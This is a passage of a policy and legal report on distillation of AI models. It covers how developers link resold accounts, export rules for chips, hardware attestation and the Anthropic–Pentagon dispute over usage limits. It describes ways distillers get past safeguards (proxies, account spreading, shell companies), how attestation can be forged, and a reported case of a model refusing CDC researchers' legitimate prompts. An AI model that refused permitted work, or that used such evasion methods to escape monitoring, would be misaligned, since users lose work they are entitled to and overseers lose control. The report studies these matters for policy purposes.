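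| Secret string or invented fact | The secret; suspect's answers | Further training may erase it | Match only if the answers contained it |
| Watermarked outputs | The key; suspect's answers | Fine-tuning on normal text can erase it | Detectable with 5% watermarked training text |
| Equality with the advertised model | A trusted copy; seller's answers | A large enough change counts as a failure | Should fail |

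### What a match is worth as evidence

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 commercial products for descent from M, and 20 of them are derived from it. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report, the test would find about 18 of the 20. It would also flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the flagged products would be false positives. A match would be much more convincing if the regulator tested a single company after a former employee had said that it used M, because there would already be a good reason for suspicion.

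The 1 percent false-match rate is uncertain because it comes from about six false matches among 672 unrelated pairs of fairly small open models. Nobody knows whether it would hold for large commercial products, and it cannot support a claim that a false match is a one-in-a-million event. The exact p-values from comparing weights or training order are more reliable because they follow from the random numbers and shuffling in the developer's own training run. An opposing expert could still ask whether the developer had really shuffled its data, or whether both models were derived from a third model.

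Both the Nikolić and Stemma evaluations also assumed that the vendor was not trying to evade the test. This is reasonable for a company that kept careless records, but less so for one that is hiding a model's origin. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model was not derived from another, and even without evasion, the Nikolić test missed 10 to 20 percent of derived models.

Zhang and colleagues say that investigators should not base enforcement solely on a score from their method, but should use it together with documentation, licences and development records. I agree, but a match can be very useful for getting those records. Suppose M's developer buys an account with the insurance start-up, runs a test and finds a strong match. Depending on its legal powers, the regulator may then have grounds to demand the start-up's weights and training logs. Comparing the weights would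 settle whether the two models are related, and the logs could show that the start-up began with M rather than one of M's relatives.

The parties could make the first test more credible by agreeing on the prompts and controls in advance and having an independent laboratory run it. The start-up could propose as a control any model that it thought better explained the similarity. If the product still agreed with M far more often than with any control, the start-up would find it hard to argue that M's developer had chosen the comparison to suit itself. The laboratory could also repeat the test later, since the start-up might change the model behind its service after learning of the accusation.

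Testing is easier for a government buyer, which can make it a condition of the contract. If the Pentagon required vendors to hand over weights for comparison with models from the ten listed developers, it could enforce much of section 1651 without taking vendors' word. But this would work only for listed models whose weights the Pentagon could obtain, and it would not detect distillation.

Even a certain match would leave some legal questions open. It would show that the start-up's product came from M, but the start-up might have had a licence, and a European regulator would still not know how much compute the start-up had used to modify M.

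A regulator would probably find no match for the Singapore company's model unless M's developer had watermarked its answers before the company collected them. The accounts that sent the ten million prompts would be better evidence, if someone could connect them to the company.

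## Finding the customer behind a reseller or a cloud provider

If M's developer itself sold the access, it can search its logs for the Singapore company's ten million prompts and find the accounts that sent them. Those accounts may be under false names or belong to a reseller that was passing on requests from several customers. Connecting them to the company therefore takes more evidence, which is split among the developer, its cloud providers and the reseller.

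### What a supplier sees when access is resold

When access is resold, the developer sees the reseller's payment details and network address, but the customers' prompts can reveal more about them than the account does. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a resold account that was opened with a randomly generated email address, used American servers to hide its location, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operator logged in through the same proxies (servers that relay traffic and conceal its source) as a group of accounts the company had already banned. Investigators concluded that the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had drafted a grant application for virus research at a state-linked laboratory, and the application described the laboratory's facilities, which the account details could not have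 revealed.

The developer may see none of this if the reseller buys through a cloud provider. Anthropic says proxy networks spread their traffic across its service and third-party clouds, so each supplier sees only some of the accounts. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

### Signals that link accounts

Looking for unusually heavy users is not enough, because an operation can spread its requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. In its September report, Anthropic describes an operation in which Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 56 each. Zhipu apparently sent over 3 million requests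 in ten days through 273 accounts, an average of about 11,000 each. A limit on volume might have caught Zhipu's accounts, but most of Moonshot's would have looked like those of occasional users.

Suppliers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. The table combines signals that Anthropic has published with indicators that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended to AI companies in September 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Each signal can have an innocent explanation.

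| Signal | What suppliers look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many accounts with the same payment method | A company paying for its staff |
| Timing | Accounts whose traffic rises and falls together; use around the clock with no idle periods | An automated service with customers in several time zones |
| Network address | Many accounts behind the same addresses or proxies | A university, or a popular privacy service |
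| Request metadata | Matching details across accounts, or sudden changes in them | Many people using the same software, or an update to it |
| Prompt structure | Thousands of variations of one prompt, all aimed at one skill | An application that wraps every request in the same instructions |
| Use against price plan | A new subscription that reaches its limit at once, or one used on the scale of a large company | A programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight |

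Request metadata is the information sent with a prompt, such as the time and the software that sent it. One example of prompt structure comes from a prompt that Anthropic saw repeatedly and published in approximate form. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any analyst might send that once, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

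Suppose M's developer finds 400 accounts whose prompts all begin with the same long instruction. They may be 400 dental practices that use the same appointment software and pay for M separately. The developer would have more reason to be suspicious if the accounts shared a few payment cards, paused at the same minutes and all moved to a new version of M on the day of its release. The subject matter also helps, because dentists' prompts will mostly be about appointments, while a rival's will concentrate on the skills it wants its own model to learn.

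This evidence might show that one operator controls the 400 accounts without showing who the operator is. To identify the operator, the developer needs something that connects the accounts to a name, such as a network address that belongs to a company or metadata that identifies an employee. Another supplier that has seen the same operator may have a more revealing record.

### The disclosure of February 2026

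Anthropic published the best-known example of this kind of attribution on 23 February 2026. All the figures are its own claims. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. The proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic did not say which of the three companies the network served.

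The company said it had attributed every campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and signs in the technical infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services. The evidence differed between the three companies.

DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection. Investigators then used the metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The accounts' users had prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers, grade answers for reinforcement learning, and produce politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents. A researcher's private project could leave the same names in the metadata, but one person would have less reason to coordinate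 a group of accounts.

The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The accounts were of several types and reached Claude in several ways, which had made it harder to see that they were connected. Anthropic linked MiniMax's accounts to the company through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. The timing is weaker evidence, because many companies were working on coding models then. But a group of accounts that moves nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, as MiniMax's did, probably has a single operator.

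Anthropic did not list the addresses or say which metadata it used. It has a good reason to keep these details private, because future distillers could use them to avoid detection. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's use as quite small and the impact of the three campaigns as very mixed. It describes most distillation as fairly benign work in which a model processes and refines data the developer already has. It adds that the companies may also have made untracked use of Claude or other American models.

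### Relays, shared resellers and a shell company

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
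| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not a fair way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 1.6 million for Alibaba and 250,000 for Moonshot. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

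According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main groups of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, presumably because all three used the same proxy service. If M's developer proves that one operator controls a group of accounts, that operator may be a reseller. The developer would still have to separate each customer's requests, or it could easily blame one company for another's prompts.

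Relaying creates a similar risk. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot silently sent some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage. An investigator who relied only on the content of the requests might have concluded that the army had opened an account with Anthropic, when the account belonged to a network that Moonshot was using.

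Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created the service to collect its users' exchanges with American models. That is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only American models because its Chinese customers can easily get Chinese models elsewhere.

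Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can remove them all together. If it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can ask users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Banned operators may still return quickly. In May 2026 the company banned a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using new subscriptions under new identities.

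### Outside evidence and China's reply

Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google also published evidence of systematic campaigns at about the same time as Anthropic's February disclosure. OpenAI described attempts to recreate the whole process by which developers train a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body to which all three companies belong, appeared on the same day as the disclosure and distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The three companies compete with those they accuse, but each has its own logs, so their agreement gives the accusations some support.

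The NSA, CISA and FBI also support the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), where they assess that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They add StepFun to the companies that Anthropic had named, and they date DeepSeek's activity back to late 2024. The report lists the American models and skills that each company targeted, but it does not explain how the agencies identified who was behind the campaigns. They may have relied partly on the developers' own reports.

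Some details in the agencies' advisory conflict with other evidence. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable to Zhipu. The agencies may know about traffic that Anthropic missed or chose not to publish. Still, the advisory is better evidence of a general pattern than of who copied which model and when.

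Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that China rejected the accusations in September and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. The article adds that Chinese companies could object that American developers trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from the web. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so nobody needed a false account to use it. The objection therefore weakens the claim that training on another company's work is wrong more than it weakens the claim that the accused companies committed fraud.

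### Buying other people's conversations

A rival can also obtain M's answers without sending M any prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used transcripts of conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Applications and routing services (which pass requests on to whichever model the customer chooses) had logged their users' conversations with Claude and sold them to the vendors. Operators of proxy services also often save their customers' exchanges without the customers' knowledge or consent.

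Account checks are almost useless here. Suppose a law firm uses M through a routing service, and the service sells the transcripts to the Singapore company. M's developer sees a law firm's ordinary requests arriving through an ordinary business customer. The Singapore company has no account with the developer, and the law firm has done nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware points out that a rival is much harder to stop when the people using the model are legitimate users.

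The developer would need evidence from another source, such as the vendor's sales records or a former employee. A watermark would also remain in the text after a sale. Anthropic does not explain how it learned of SenseTime's purchase, but it says SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts and to launch and monitor training runs. That may be how Anthropic found out, though a more careful buyer would have used a different model for this work.

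Developers can forbid intermediaries to store or sell conversations, and they can audit the larger ones. Users have as much reason to want this as developers do, because the transcripts may contain a firm's contracts or a patient's letters. A user who chose a service for its low price probably did not realise that the operator might sell the transcripts. A ban will not affect unauthorised resellers, who are already breaking the developer's terms.

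Developers can also collect data from the users of their own models. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved the sessions of people using its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Most of the traffic to Claude began as a free trial of one model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the trial partly to attract developers whose sessions it could replay. Many of the MiMo users came through routing services popular in Europe and the United States, and their names and company data reached Anthropic along with the replayed requests.

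### How many flags are right

A supplier with many customers has to apply its signals automatically. As in the regulator's search for products derived from M, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the real cases are. Suppose M's developer has a million accounts and a check that catches 90 percent of the illicit ones but also flags 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones.

| | 1% of accounts are illicit | 0.01% of accounts are illicit |
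|---|---|---|
| Illicit accounts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Illicit accounts flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Legitimate accounts | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |

Both columns have almost the same number of false alarms, but in the right-hand one the developer flags about 11 innocent customers for each guilty one. The developer will not know which column matches its situation, because it can count only the illicit accounts it has found.

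A second check can make the flags much more accurate. Suppose the developer examines the 1,090 flagged accounts in the right-hand column with another test that also catches 90 percent of illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. About 81 illicit accounts and 10 legitimate ones remain, so 89 percent of the final flags are right. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests flag customers who use a privacy service to hide their location, a journalist wrongly flagged by the first will probably be flagged by the second too, and the real figure will be much lower.

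The acceptable error rate also depends on what the developer does with a flag. If it asks for proof of identity, a wrongly flagged customer loses some time and has to hand over a document. Closing the account could break a small company's product. A ban also needs better evidence when the developer publicly names the supposed culprit, as Anthropic did.

Better identification can also threaten users' privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports an X user's observation that tracing accounts to named people sounds like an ability to de-anonymise users with relative ease. The same metadata that led Anthropic to DeepSeek's researchers could presumably identify a dissident or a whistleblower who uses Claude under a false name. Suppliers can reduce the risk by limiting which employees may run such searches and by deleting the data sooner, although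 earlier deletion makes slow campaigns harder to find.

### Blocking, billing and altering answers

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced newer measures and said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of Claude's reasoning tokens than before, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Claude writes these tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and distillers value them because a student model can learn the method as well as the result.

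According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, blocks attempts to extract it with a two-stage classifier (a program that sorts requests), and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic also links accounts by their wording, payment methods and the timing of their requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Claude also gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen or purchased transcripts less useful even if nobody identifies the buyer.

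Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for the classifier that detects extraction attempts, not for a check on accounts like the one in the table. If the rate applies to each request, a customer who sends 1,000 legitimate requests could have about one blocked. A customer whose work resembles distillation, such as a researcher studying how models reason, would probably have more.

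The claimed fall of 90 to 99 percent also needs some caution. Anthropic counted the tokens on its own platform, and it can count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller switched to a method the company had not noticed, the count would fall as if the distiller had stopped. KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited the figure and that distillers may have turned to other suppliers. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu had given up on Fable's protected cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic does not know how long its measures will hold against new techniques.

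These measures also burden legitimate customers. Some developers had to change their software because new accounts can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer. This makes repeated attempts expensive for a distiller, but it also charges customers whose requests the classifier blocks by mistake. The company also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and giving up those sales is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

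Suppliers can also give suspected distillers worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend "subtly" altering responses, and Help Net Security lists suggestions such as varying the reasoning, making the style inconsistent and moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic had already apologised in June for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered answers to suspected distillers, and said it would visibly send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Researchers had objected that silently degraded answers could distort their evaluations.

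*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post from the time, gives a different account. It treats distillation as one of the areas where Anthropic already told users about the switch to Opus, and objects to silent restrictions on developing frontier language models. Both accounts describe a silent restriction that users disliked.

Secretly altering answers has an advantage over refusing, because a distiller who sees a refusal knows at once which attempt failed. But it makes the base-rate problem worse, because innocent customers would not know to complain. In the right-hand column of the table, 11 of every 12 customers receiving altered answers would be innocent. A hospital or an engineering firm could act on an answer that the supplier had deliberately made worse. Visible blocking seems better unless the supplier has already confirmed who is behind the account.

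### Customer checks for cloud providers

So far, suppliers have mostly run these checks by choice. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered rented computers on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have applied to a company that sold only M's answers. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rest.

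The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses intermediaries by controlling the chips they buy. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to or for a company headquartered in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and the 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

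A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or a little over 300 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

At 10^15 operations a second each, 760 chips would need about 15 months to carry out the 3×10^25 operations that M's developer used, but under four hours for the fine-tuner's 10^22. The threshold is low enough to hinder a company that wants to train a model like M from scratch, but far too high to stop one from fine-tuning an existing model on M's answers. Anthropic argued in February that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. That is true of training a large student model, but the answers used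 for training are generated on machines run by Anthropic or its cloud providers.

Suppose a data centre in Portugal wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent all of them to the Singapore company. That is 15.8 million TPP, so the chip supplier has to find out who the customer is.

If the Singapore company's ultimate parent is in Beijing, the supplier needs a licence. According to Holland & Knight, BIS expects suppliers to consider control as well as ownership. The supplier also needs a licence if the Singapore company is independent but trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. Checking only the name on the rental contract would miss both cases. Ownership checks may not achieve much against a company like MiniMax's alleged shell, which does not disclose its parent.

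The chip supplier does not deal with the Singapore company, so it has to ask the data centre what checks it made. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the supplier a strong reason to ask and to insist on an answer. However, the data centre may have promised its customers confidentiality, and it could lose the chips by keeping that promise.

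The data centre's duties continue after delivery. If it rents the chips to a Portuguese bank and two years later to the Singapore company, BIS treats the change of customer as a transfer that needs a licence, provided the new customer falls under the rule. Katten notes that this applies even if the data centre has since changed owners, and that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients of the requirement in writing.

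Data centres that operate as a single pool count as one site under the threshold. It is less clear whether BIS will count several customers together or separately. Katten describes the limit as applying to "a" restricted company and advises data centres to track each group of related customers against it. Holland & Knight and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) refer to companies in the plural. Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would use 14.2 million TPP if counted together, but 4.7 million if counted separately.

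BIS also says that an older restriction already applied when a restricted company bought the capacity or used more than half of it remotely. Some data centres that thought they were complying may therefore have been breaking the rules, and BIS encourages them to come forward. Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first. Data centres that already provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027 if the 90 days started when the rule took effect.

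The compliance costs fall mostly on companies without Chinese customers. A data centre in Europe that serves only European banks still has to document who owns them, because its chip supplier will ask. Dechert warns lenders that a delayed licence can affect a project's construction schedule, income and the value of its equipment as collateral. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, and exporters that use this exception must report to BIS monthly. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

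The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them over a network. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to identify that customer.

Katten recommends that data centres ban resale in their contracts and reserve the right to audit customers and to suspend or end their service. It also warns that an opaque reseller or broker can make a licence necessary, which may do more to discourage anonymous resale than the developers' bans have. It advises data centres to ask customers what they will use the chips for, including whether they will train models. A data centre that rents out machines without managing the software on them usually cannot check the answer.

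## Learning what a model is used for after it has been supplied

A data centre can ask a customer what it will do with rented chips, but it usually has to take the answer on trust. M's developer has the same problem when it asks what a customer will do with the model. The ministry that acquired M for translation and later used it to choose targets may have been honest at the time of the sale. The developer still knows who its customer is, but it cannot infer from that how the model is being used.

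The table lists what suppliers can do about this.

| Means | Who learns what | When it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract clauses | The supplier learns what the customer promised | The customer breaks the promise quietly | In use |
| Log review | Whoever holds the logs sees the requests | The customer keeps the logs, or a request doesn't reveal its purpose | In use for hosted access |
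| List of approved users | The supplier knows who has the model and why they asked for it | An approved user does something else with it | In use for a few of the strongest models |
| Deployment on the customer's network | The customer can see everything, the supplier only what the customer reports | The customer doesn't report | In use, especially in defence |
| Attestation and licence keys | Whoever checks the chip's report learns what software it runs | Someone tampers with the hardware, or puts approved software to a forbidden use | In use to protect data and weights; a proposal as a check on end use |

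### Contract terms

A usage policy lists things the customer agrees not to do with the model. Developers also commonly ban resale, reserve a right to audit the customer and say when they may end the contract.

An audit mostly turns up what the customer records anyway, such as which employees had accounts. If an officer reads M's answer on one screen and types it into a targeting system on another, the auditor may find no trace of it. Many customers also resist audits for good reasons. A law firm, for example, can't let a software supplier read its clients' files.

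Intermediaries weaken these promises further. If M's developer sells to a contractor and the contractor sells to a ministry, the developer's contract is with the contractor. The ministry is bound only if the contractor copied the restrictions into its contract with the ministry. Even then, the developer may have no direct claim against the ministry if it ignores them. If the customer holds the weights, ending the contract at most puts it under a legal duty to delete them.

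### Logs

A supplier that holds the logs can sometimes see directly how a model is used. For example, Anthropic's account of a Moonshot customer analysing surveillance footage came from the content of requests. Requests from agents (models that use software tools to work through a task) tend to reveal more than chat does, because they include the files the agent opens and the commands it runs.

But the purpose of many requests isn't obvious. Suppose a customer asks M to translate forty intercepted messages and list every place and time they mention. An aid agency planning a convoy might want that, and so might a unit planning an air strike. The supplier also can't see what the customer does with the answer. A careful customer can divide a task among several suppliers so that none sees enough to recognise it.

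Some customers won't let the supplier keep their requests. One compromise is a program that scores each request for risk and stores only the score. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security users, has a safeguard of this kind. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't access the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. Presumably the department or whoever runs the platform could use the scores to check its own staff.

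### Approved users

A developer can refuse to sell its strongest models to anyone it has not approved. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic let a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test the model under its Project Glasswing programme. HSF Kramer also cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. The Commerce Department's list of June 2026 similarly exempted some organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

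A short customer list makes the other checks more practical. A developer with forty customers can ask each one to describe its project, then compare the description with the logs. For example, a company that asked for the model to find flaws in its own browser should mostly be sending its own code. If it starts sending a competitor's code, the developer can ask why.

The list covers organisations, and an approved organisation may have 100,000 employees. Lists also tend to grow. By mid-April, according to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. A developer that could interview forty companies may know very little about how a whole government uses the model.

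### Chips that report what they run

When M runs on a customer's own machine, the developer could ask the chip instead of the customer. In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of the software it is running. The process usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads.
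3. The developer's server sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the number together with the hashes, so the customer cannot reuse an old report.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software.
5. If they match, the developer sends a licence key that decrypts M's weights inside a protected part of the machine.

The key can expire, say after 30 days, so that the customer must pass the check again. On a network with no outside connection, somebody would have to carry the renewal in by hand, or the customer would have to run the key server, which would remove much of the supplier's control. An offline licence also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

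Cloud providers already sell machines that work this way, under the name confidential computing, mostly so that customers can check that the provider cannot read their data. Nvidia's H100 chip can sign such reports. Using these reports to find out what a foreign buyer does with a model is still a proposal.

Attestation can show that a particular version of M is running without unapproved add-ons and alongside a filter or logging program, but it can't show why somebody sent a request. A ministry running genuine software could still use M to choose targets if the filter did not recognise the requests.

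The customer also has the machine in its own building, with plenty of time to attack it. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge reports. An attacker who extracts M's decrypted weights even once can copy them to ordinary machines that produce no reports. Attestation also doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone can download the unencrypted file.

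### How Claude reached the Pentagon

The best-documented case of a developer trying to limit a military customer's use of its model is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In November 2024 Anthropic, AWS and the data company Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other contractors built Claude into their products or used it to make them.

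Those platform partners agreed to a special usage policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which the policy for ordinary customers restricts more tightly. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department seems to have been content with these terms for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

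In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a new clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such a clause.

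Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later remarked that the department was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

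### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Once it had delivered a model to the department or a prime contractor, it could not access, change or shut down that copy. Cloud providers and the department tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic only answered their questions. The government did not dispute these facts, though the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took most of them from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector sales and delivery.

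Anthropic learned how its models were used from what other people told it. Feedback from its government customers was good apart from the arguments over restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reported that Claude was refusing some of its researchers' prompts. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work.

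Military operations were harder to learn about. Michael said in a declaration that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a company that supplies the department with operational software. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, objected to the operation or had some other concern, or how the executive knew about it. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic put press reports on the court record that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The company may have known more than it could say about a classified matter, but its own systems could not have confirmed or contradicted those reports.

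Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach of its two prohibitions only from a contractor, an official, a leak or a journalist. The government objected even to having to ask the company for exceptions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition, which he described as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy.

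### The government's argument and the company's

The government argued that elected officials and commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier must not have a veto over their decisions. It worried that Claude might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation and cost lives. It also argued that nobody can fully inspect a model, so a supplier that dislikes the military's decisions could hide something harmful in the next version. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argued that the August ruling underrated the operational uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

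Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a ban on unlawful uses would not cover much of what worried it. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

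The government's fear of refusals has some basis, since the CDC did run into them, though with a different version of Claude. Its fear of interference during an operation had much less support. Michael first said that Anthropic would probably alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he left this claim out and discussed only the risk from updates.

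A licence key that expired every 30 days would have given Anthropic roughly the power that Michael first described. Any army is likely to object to this, so a developer that wants to sell to one may not ask for such a key.

### Two courts, two statutes

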